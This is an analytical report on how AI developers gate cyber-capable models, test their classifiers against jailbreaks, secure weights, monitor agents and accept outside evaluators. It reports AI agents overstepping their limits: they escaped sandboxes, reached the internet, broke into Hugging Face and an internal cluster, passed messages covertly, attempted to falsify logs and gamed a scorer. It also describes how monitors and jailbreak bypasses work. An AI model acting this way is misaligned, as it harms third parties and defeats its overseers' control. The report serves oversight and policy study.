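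OpenAI found its GPT-6 Astra model to be Critical in cybersecurity. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that customers in OpenAI's Daybreak programme received the model first, on 3 September, with a wider release to follow. Ordinary users get the model with its standard safeguards.

Daybreak has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks and advanced research. On older models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, customers in both tiers get fewer refusals. On Astra, only organisations with Red approval do, and a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval in addition to Red. Some safeguards still apply to Red customers. Setting a higher bar for stronger models is sensible because criminals are more likely to have alternatives to the older ones.

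Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google first offered a version of Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails to its own teams and members of its Fairwind Program. Google planned to strengthen the safeguards before releasing the model more widely, starting with paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers. The safety of the early release depends heavily on Google having chosen the right partners. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, counted more than 650 partners when the programme launched on 2 September.

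| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use the unrestricted or less restricted model first | Named partners in Project Glasswing | Approved Daybreak organisations | Fairwind partners and Google's own teams |
| Who can apply | Organisations; individuals for the lowest tier | Organisations; individuals for Blue | Organisations, through their Google Cloud account team |
| Who decides | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI | Google |
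| What it has published about selection | Evidence required from each kind of applicant, and reasons for refusal | Factors it considers, and security requirements | Priority groups, background checks and rules of use |
| What the public gets | The same model, with an older one answering blocked requests | The same model with standard safeguards | A later release with safeguards |

Anthropic's criteria are the most useful, because applicants can work out which documents they need. Anthropic also explains why it might refuse an application. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and about places where somebody could legally force a user to hand over access.

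OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A small charity would have trouble guessing how it rates on the last criterion. Google DeepMind says its *Fairwind Program* will check an organisation's security history and "record of ethical operations", but gives little idea of what would make an organisation fail. In July, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) found no published selection criteria for an earlier restricted model, so naming these checks is some progress.

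### Testing whether a block is strong enough

A developer has to show that determined people rarely get past a block and that the block allows most harmless work. Either result means little without the other, since a classifier that refused every request would be very secure but would also stop all harmless work.

Anthropic reported that in its own hacking evaluations, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in those runs, so the results show that the block covers the right subjects but not that it can withstand an attack. An outside partner then sent the model harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. However, each request was a single message, and a real attacker could keep adjusting a conversation for hours.

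The best evidence came from a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for weaknesses they find. Participants found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though AISI made progress towards one in a separate, brief test.

Red-team hours give a rough limit on how strong a block is. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1,000*r*), which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.003. At 95% confidence, the bounty result therefore rules out only rates above about one jailbreak every 334 hours. That is about two months of full-time work for one person, which a criminal group could easily manage.

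The calculation weights every hour of testing equally, but the best testers achieve more per hour, as AISI showed when it succeeded against GPT-5.5 in six hours. A developer should therefore also report who the testers were and what they could see.

Amazon researchers soon found a way past part of the block, and on 12 June, three days after release, the US government imposed the export controls that took both models offline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as minor. The model had identified some software flaws and showed how to exploit one, and several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

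Even blocking 99% of attempts would be weak protection against somebody who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Developers therefore combine classifiers with account monitoring, which should catch such a person well before the hundredth attempt.

The number of jailbreaks is also a poor measure of their severity. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are drafting a scale that would rate a jailbreak by how much it lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily others could learn it. Such a scale would have helped in June, when the company and the government seem to have disagreed about how serious one finding was. But the companies drafting it would benefit from low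 scores, so governments should probably have a say in the scoring.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, so a small bypass may reach only the harmless requests near the boundary. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and the classifier it added after the Amazon report flags ordinary programming work more often. The company gave no figure for the increase.

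At launch, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of Fable 5's sessions. An average this low can still include a few people who are interrupted far more often. If security workers accounted for 2% of sessions and the classifiers interrupted 90% of theirs, that would add only 1.8 percentage points to the overall rate. A more informative figure would be the rate of wrongly blocked requests for each profession that the safeguards are likely to affect.

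### Ten dangerous requests in ten million

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. On average, it catches 9.9 dangerous requests a day and wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

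The classifier is still useful because it narrows 10 million requests to about 10,000 that need attention. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer responds. If a weaker model answers the flagged requests, 10,000 people a day get a slightly worse answer. If the developer closes the accounts, it bans a thousand innocent customers for every attacker. A developer can therefore block a request on weak evidence but needs much better evidence to punish a user.

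Second-stage review provides some of that evidence. A larger model that is too slow and expensive to run on every request examines only the flagged ones, along with the rest of the conversation. Suppose it recognises 95% of the flagged requests that are dangerous and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms.

| | Real dangers flagged per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
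|---|---|---|---|
| After the first classifier | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| After second-stage review | 9.4 | 100 | 8.6% |

People can then check the remaining 109 alarms. At ten minutes each, these would occupy two or three people working eight-hour days, compared with about 209 people for the original alarms. However, the two stages together miss about six dangerous requests every ten days, while the classifier alone misses one. The developer can avoid most of these additional misses by keeping the original block in place and using the second stage only to decide which accounts to investigate.

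The second stage will probably do worse than this in practice, because it and the classifier will tend to make mistakes on the same requests. Both may flag a legitimate security researcher's request as an attack. If the second stage confirmed 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, people would have to check about 1,000 of them every day.

Counting alarms by account also helps. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 500,000 users who make 20 each. By chance, about 9,900 innocent users would trigger at least one false alarm in a day, but only about 94 would trigger two or more. An attacker who made several dangerous requests would almost certainly trigger two. The weakness is again that false alarms are not random. A researcher who triggers one will probably trigger ten. A developer that has already vetted the researcher can remove many of these predictable false alarms.

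### Delays for defenders

The most immediate objection to restricting access is that it keeps good tools from cyber defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. An attacker can use a model with weaker safeguards while a hospital's security team is still applying for access.

Argon shows what a delay could cost. Google says the model found a critical flaw in healthcare software that hospitals use worldwide, one that earlier frontier models had missed. A hospital without access to Argon probably couldn't have found it. But the example also supports gating, because the first people to find the flaw were working with Google to fix it. (Google did not say whether anybody had patched the software.)

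Companies have two good replies. Approval can be quick, as with Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier, and companies can sell the defensive result without selling the whole capability. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes a version of Mythos that returns only flaws and suggested patches and refuses requests to carry out an attack. A person has to approve each patch. Customers who need only this can skip most of the vetting, but the developer still has to check that they own the code, because a vulnerability report is also useful to an attacker.

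Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* makes the more debatable point that the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. If volunteers who maintain a program already have 300 unread reports, giving 50 more people a better tool for finding flaws will mostly add to the backlog. This is a fair argument for sending help to maintainers first, but a poor reason to delay access for a company that wants to examine its own code and has staff ready to fix it.

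### Choosing who gets protected

Gating also gives a few companies power over whose systems are safe. Project Glasswing's launch partners were all American, and all but the Linux Foundation were large companies. Two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and got early access to a tool their smaller competitors lacked. Google asks Fairwind applicants to contact their Google Cloud account team, which puts organisations that use another cloud provider at a disadvantage.

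There was a reasonable case for the original list. Starting with the makers of common software helps the most people per approved user, even if it looks like favouritism. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, whereas a regional water company can protect only itself.

The case gets weaker as the programmes grow, because the remaining applicants differ mainly in how well they can protect their own systems. Subsidies help a little. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites infrastructure operators, non-profits and open-source maintainers to apply for cheaper access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* promises $35 million in credits for open-source security. Neither helps an organisation that can pay but has been rejected. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which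 helps those who left out a document but not those who think the decision was unfair.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that regulators or standards bodies, rather than developers, set the conditions for access to AI systems. The proposal has three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. A system would go into the highest tier indicated by any of four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record. A less capable model that controls a power grid could therefore need tighter restrictions than a more capable one that writes essays.

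A public body would be more accountable than a company, but might be slower and could favour its own country. The US government already takes part in decisions on Anthropic's top tier, so a foreign electricity company may need Washington's goodwill to test its defences with Mythos. A more practical first step would be to let companies keep doing the checks, but require them to publish their refusals by country and reason, and give rejected applicants an independent body to appeal to.

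### Open-weight models

All these restrictions depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Toh and Jain point out that a developer permanently gives up that control once it publishes the weights. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from an open-weight model for less than $200 of computing. Critics of gating conclude that it is largely futile because an open-weight model with the same capability will soon follow.

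In December 2025, AISI estimated that the gap between the best open and closed models was roughly four to eight months. That estimate is a year old and is about general ability, so the gap for a particular redline capability could be longer or shorter. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. This shows that open-weight models can do some routine security work, but not that they can match Mythos on the hardest attacks.

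A gap of four to eight months still helps defenders who can use it, since a browser maker could find and fix hundreds of flaws in that time. It is much less useful to defenders who spend it waiting for approval. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners in April 2026 but did not open Mythos-class access to general applications until October. That six-month delay is in the middle of AISI's range, so many security teams could have received the capability at about the same time as attackers got an open-weight equivalent.

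This is a reason to widen access to cyber capabilities quickly, on a schedule based on when comparable open-weight models are likely to appear, but not to lift the restrictions on the first day, when attackers have no equivalent and the most important software is still unpatched.

Biology differs from cybersecurity because there are few legitimate users to give access to and no patch to distribute. An eight-month delay would cover only part of the time needed to build biological defences, but it would still be useful.

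## Securing a model with redline capabilities inside the company

Rules about customers don't stop someone who steals a model's weights, and they often don't apply to the company's own workers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, a gap that better vetting of outside biologists would not have closed.

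Some models never reach customers. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, a model more capable than Mythos 5 that it has no plans to release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The danger from such a model comes from thieves, staff and the automated agents that run on it inside the company.

Testing a model with its safeguards off can also cause harm. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in cyber tests run by two outside partners.

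### Five levels of security for weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should usually stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
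| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or take an easy opportunity |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | The same agencies when the weights are a top priority |

SL2 mostly consists of ordinary good practice, such as keeping weights only on servers, tracking every copy and paying outsiders to look for weaknesses. It does not address the risk from insiders, which RAND considers one of the biggest for a company at that level. At SL3, employees can use the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy, and the company tightly controls who may use that software.

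The size of the weights helps the defenders. If the weights fill two terabytes, a thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in about four and a half hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying takes 23 days, and the security team has a good chance of noticing. The limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk, so RAND's security levels combine many kinds of protection.

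No company can easily prove which level it has reached. RAND describes its lists of measures as a starting point, not a compliance standard. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but said that none of this is public. SL5 is much further away. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for that level, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known.

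Protecting the weights is not enough if a rival can steal the method used to make them. In July 2026 RAND extended its five levels to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind a model. These are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

### Which level each framework requires

Of the three main frameworks, only Google's ties its thresholds directly to RAND's levels. The table uses the 2025 version of each.

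| Framework | Threshold | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Weapons, cyber and harmful manipulation | SL2 recommended |
| Google | AI research, acceleration | SL3 recommended |
| Google | AI research, automation | SL4 recommended |
| Anthropic | Non-novel weapons; automating an entry-level researcher | ASL-3, aimed at criminals, terrorists and corporate spies but not at states or sophisticated insiders |
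| Anthropic | Dramatic acceleration of AI research | At least ASL-4, aimed at states |
| OpenAI | High | Controls that meet OpenAI's own High standard |
| OpenAI | Critical | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate controls |

Google recommends its strongest security for models that can do AI research, because a thief with enough computing power could use one to build more dangerous models. Its recommendation of SL2 for models that could help with weapons is harder to defend. Google worries that these models would help attackers with low to medium resources. Such attackers may be unable to break into Google, but they could buy the model from a criminal syndicate that had stolen it, and SL2 is not meant to stop a syndicate from doing so.

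Anthropic dropped this scheme when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* now sets public security goals, which include preventing sabotage and manipulation of models as well as theft.

### The Hugging Face incident

RAND's levels are about people trying to get in. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models got out.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a difficult hacking test, on several models with reduced safeguards. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) without internet access. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for what followed, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

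The behaviour had begun during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent first messaged other agents on 12 May, and that the first unintended internet access occurred on 26 May. The agents were leaving notes in an internal service that supplied them with software. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

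A week later the agents' activity knocked the service out. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. A day earlier, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI shut down the research model and locked its weights in restricted storage.

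OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical but took part anyway, and a few refused.

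Impossible tasks were a major cause of the attack. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Agents that could not solve a task looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI emphasises that they were searching for solutions online, but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had the answer and wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. If the investigators are right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

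The two reports also differ on whether agents managed to falsify records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different record from the ones the agents falsified. Since OpenAI now relies heavily on monitoring, it should explain the difference.

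The three outside researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, took no payment and concentrated on the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers could say whether anything important was missing. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but the public must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of why its staff did not stop the agents sooner.

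### What OpenAI had assumed

OpenAI had treated an agent as isolated if it had no direct internet connection. But the agents could reach a shared service that was connected to the internet. The weakness of that one service undid the separation between thousands of sandboxes.

It had also expected agents in separate sandboxes to act separately. A developer that runs redline tests on one agent at a time may underestimate what hundreds can do together. Wijk and colleagues thought that some of what the group achieved was probably beyond any single agent of similar ability, even one with much more time.

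OpenAI gave its internal tests less protection than its products. It monitored most of its internal coding agents and many training runs, but not the tests involved in the incident. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors while studying this incident, and the monitors may do worse on other kinds of misbehaviour.

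OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. This might not be enough on its own. Suppose 3% of 20,000 agents would attack without those protections. A hundredfold reduction would cut the number that attack from 600 to six, and any of the six could share what it finds with the others.

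People at OpenAI had noticed warning signs before the break-in, so better detection would not have solved the whole problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. One internal team saw agents using the message board in late May, and the June alert came two weeks before the break-in. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI lacked a clear rule for when staff should stop a run.

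### OpenAI's standard of 18 August

On 18 August, OpenAI set out new requirements for its research. Code that a model writes must run in a stronger sandbox. Higher-risk work has more barriers between it and the internet, so that breaking through one service should not be enough to get online. OpenAI also uses AI models to attack its own defences and find weaknesses. The strictest rules apply to all cyber work and to Astra.

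Monitoring is now compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For Astra, it covers all tool use. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at each token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which check the model's available reasoning and actions for problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

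OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, it goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule was missing in June. It puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as the "cannot rule out" standard does for capabilities. But it could still allow an hour of dangerous activity after the first detection, and longer if the monitors are slow to detect it. In July, more than 50 agents joined the message board and sent over 1,000 messages within a few hours of the first one. An hour is short enough to stop a slow campaign like that before it reaches another company, but perhaps not if the model is more capable.

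OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the cost of the inference it monitors, not to the cost of all its computing. (Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights.) eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) likened this to giving up a fifth of a computing cluster, which overstates the cost. If a company spends $100 million on inference that it monitors, the monitors add $20 million, or a sixth of the new total. If monitored inference makes up only half of its original computing bill, the bill rises by 10%.

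### Anthropic's changes of 31 August

Anthropic was responding to three break-ins by its own models, which happened after an outside testing partner mistakenly left internet access open. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, the earliest was in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began checking its records two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it may have learned of the break-ins only because a competitor disclosed a similar problem.

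Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company changed.

| | OpenAI, 18 August | Anthropic, 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Stronger sandboxes for code that models write | Stronger sandboxes for high-risk internal cyber tests |
| Internet access | More barriers for higher-risk work | None by default in cyber tests |
| Response to a serious flag | Staff pause the activity if they cannot dismiss the flag in 30 minutes | A classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person |
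| Work monitored as it happens | Tool use in training and tests by models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level; all tool use by Astra | Tests and higher-risk training environments |
| Outside testers | Not part of the announcement | Must commit to a set of practices |
| Published cost | About 20% of the inference monitored | No figure |

Anthropic's classifier is faster because it acts before the model's command runs. It looks for narrower signs of trouble, such as attempts to escape or unexpected internet access, and if it misses one, there may be nobody watching. OpenAI's investigators examine longer sequences of behaviour but rely on people to stop that behaviour. The two approaches would work well together. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

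Anthropic's rules for outside testers address some causes of the July incidents. Before a test, the testers must confirm that the task is solvable and have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision. Each prompt must state what the model may attack and, rather than claim that there is no internet access, tell the model not to use it. In the earlier tests, Anthropic's models were told they had no internet access when they did, which may have encouraged them to treat real systems as simulated.

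Anthropic also looked for causes in training. In the spring it had frozen changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. Some rewarded cheating or contained broken tasks. Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments that models could cheat in. In simulations, it tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. This supports the idea that rewarding small forms of cheating can produce much worse behaviour, although another AI model simulated the targets.

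On 26 August OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is also building a system that ends tests automatically if the staff it alerts do not respond. Anthropic acknowledged in a later assessment of its incidents that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has added a deliberately misconfigured hacking test with no permitted solution, to see whether a model stops or looks elsewhere.

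Limits on access to weights received less attention than sandboxes in these announcements. Anthropic had already reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. As part of this effort, which began in April, it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These measures help against both thieves and escaping models, since both need a way to send data out.

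### Stopping work

A developer that doesn't yet know what went wrong can still stop the work. Several did so in 2026.

| Stop | What stopped | What allowed it to restart | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Moving each kind of work to new controls | Delays to research; no figure |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Stronger defences, wider monitoring and evidence from smaller runs | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
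| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models; higher-risk training environments | New classifiers, and testers' commitment to the new practices | Several weeks for training; some environments still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of most of its capable models | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards | A "competitive cost"; no figure |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The public release planned for October | Not known | A lost or delayed product |
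| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | A planned start in January | At least six weeks |

Fortune (2026) describes the August pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any part of its development over safety. Nolan (2026) calls Anthropic the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause. Neither company stopped all development, which probably made the decisions easier. OpenAI's smaller training runs also gave it evidence about whether the new safeguards worked.

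While Anthropic's outside cyber tests were on hold, outsiders learned less about what its unreleased models could do. If a developer pauses testing for a long time but keeps training, it could end up with a more dangerous model and older information about it. A company that has to stop its tests should usually slow training too.

The September pause suggests that OpenAI restarted too early or fixed too little. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed an internet restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had restarted its largest run 23 days earlier. It stopped the affected run and then paused most work on its most capable models. It responded much faster than in July, and there is no sign that this agent attacked anyone, so the August changes may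 have limited the damage. But they did not reliably keep agents off the internet, which was one of their main purposes.

OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. Outsiders cannot check a condition like that, and the people who decide whether the company is confident are also the ones a delay would hurt. A better condition would be a test chosen in advance, such as whether the company's strongest model tries to escape for a month and fails, with someone outside the research team judging the result.

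On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This finding concerned the model's propensity rather than its capability, so a framework with only capability thresholds might have allowed the release. Shelving a model protects customers, but OpenAI would also have to restrict or stop internal use to protect against what the model does inside the company.

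### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training its next model from November to January to allow more time for security and alignment work, Business Standard reports. The delay did not follow an incident, and Anthropic was not acting on its earlier pledge to pause, which it had dropped in February.

Anthropic also announced an experimental 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors with less and less human involvement.

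Under this rule, each 14-day wait delays the next model by less than 14 days, however much the new model would speed up research. Suppose it would double the speed. During the wait, Anthropic's researchers do 14 days of work instead of 28, measured at the old speed. Once they have the model, they make up the missing 14 days of work in seven, so the next model is delayed by about a week. If the new model would speed up research by only 20%, the delay is a little over two days.

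The wait would slow progress only slightly when a new generation takes many months. It would slow progress most if AI shortened the cycle, which is the situation the rule is meant for. A company that could produce a generation in four weeks, as in OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research, might need up to six with the wait.

The wait's value before then depends on how Anthropic uses the time. In two weeks, Anthropic can run many automated tests and outside experts can look for serious problems, but a laboratory trial takes months. The wait reportedly ends after a fixed period, whatever the tests find. It also covers only research on more capable models, so employees could presumably use the new model for other work from the first day. The Hugging Face attack began in a safety test, and a rule like this would not have stopped that test.

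## Outside checks and limits shared by all developers

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm that it delayed its next training run, or that its researchers leave a new model alone for 14 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the run begin. The author still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company had already mentioned a delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Most safety decisions never appear in a prospectus, so someone from outside has to examine the evidence, and what they can conclude depends on how much the developer lets them see.

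### Four degrees of access

| What the outsider gets | What they can check | What they still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the developer's reasons fit its own policy | Whether the results are accurate and complete |
| The finished model | What the model does for an ordinary customer | What it can do without safeguards |
| The model without safeguards, and unredacted evidence | The model's full ability, how well the safeguards work, and whether redactions hide anything important | Evidence that the developer never mentioned |
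| Daily work inside the company | Whether staff follow the company's rules, and incidents as they happen | Anything the company excludes, or that they have no time to read |

Suppose outsiders want to check the claim that Heron, the hypothetical model, broke into fourteen of twenty practice networks. Someone with only the system card can ask whether fourteen should have triggered the developer's alert. A customer can try the model on other networks, but a refusal would not show whether it could break in. A tester who can switch off the safeguards can repeat the experiment properly. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access like an employee's, might learn that the engineers ran the test three times and reported the lowest score.

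METR saw unredacted evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025. According to METR (2025), Anthropic supplied internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. Outside reviews can still leave much unchecked, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) shows. The section of the risk report it covered relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised for the public. METR had seen some of this material through other work, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

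In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that in the company's long reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). His solution was to put evaluators inside the company.

### METR inside Anthropic

Amodei promised on 12 September that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted the evaluators to verify that a company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models.

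Six METR employees had started at Anthropic by 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

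This is a large improvement on METR's earlier reviews, in which Anthropic or OpenAI had a say over the published text. The change took some negotiation. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. Those in the middle tier can publish without approval but have less access. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The evaluators reviewing the redline with perhaps the worst consequences therefore have the weakest publication rights. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access after the review.

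METR's independence is good but incomplete. It takes no payment for risk assessments, but it relies on developers for access and free tokens. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic itself requires evaluators to be independent, which means owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR can't do these assessments without Anthropic's permission, so it does depend on the company operationally to some extent. Anthropic also chose METR and could choose another evaluator.

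Six people may be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right that six people cannot audit everything, but they could still do a lot by choosing a few decisions at random and following each from the first test to release, since staff would not know in advance which decisions METR would examine.

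thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the developers have fallen short of their promise of employee-like access because they are protecting intellectual property. The exclusion of model architecture supports him. Anthropic's reason is that METR staff may also work with its competitors, which is fair, but a change in architecture could make a model's reasoning much harder to monitor. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong enough reason.

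### Who picks the auditor

An embedded evaluator who discovers something alarming can publish it, but Anthropic still decides whether to release the model. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, has the same limitation. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

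1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers and receives the auditors' reports.

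This structure is sensible, and banks have used something similar for years. The board committee is particularly useful because managers can easily ignore an auditor who reports only to them. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Each company arranges its own audit, so it presumably chooses and pays the auditor.

Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has turned to a registry of auditors. A registry can keep out incompetent firms, but developers could still look for the most lenient firm on the list, and an audit requirement does little good if they can hire it. An annual audit would also often examine a redline decision after people had been using the model for months, since developers release models more than once a year. Anthropic, for example, released new or updated models in July, September and November 2026.

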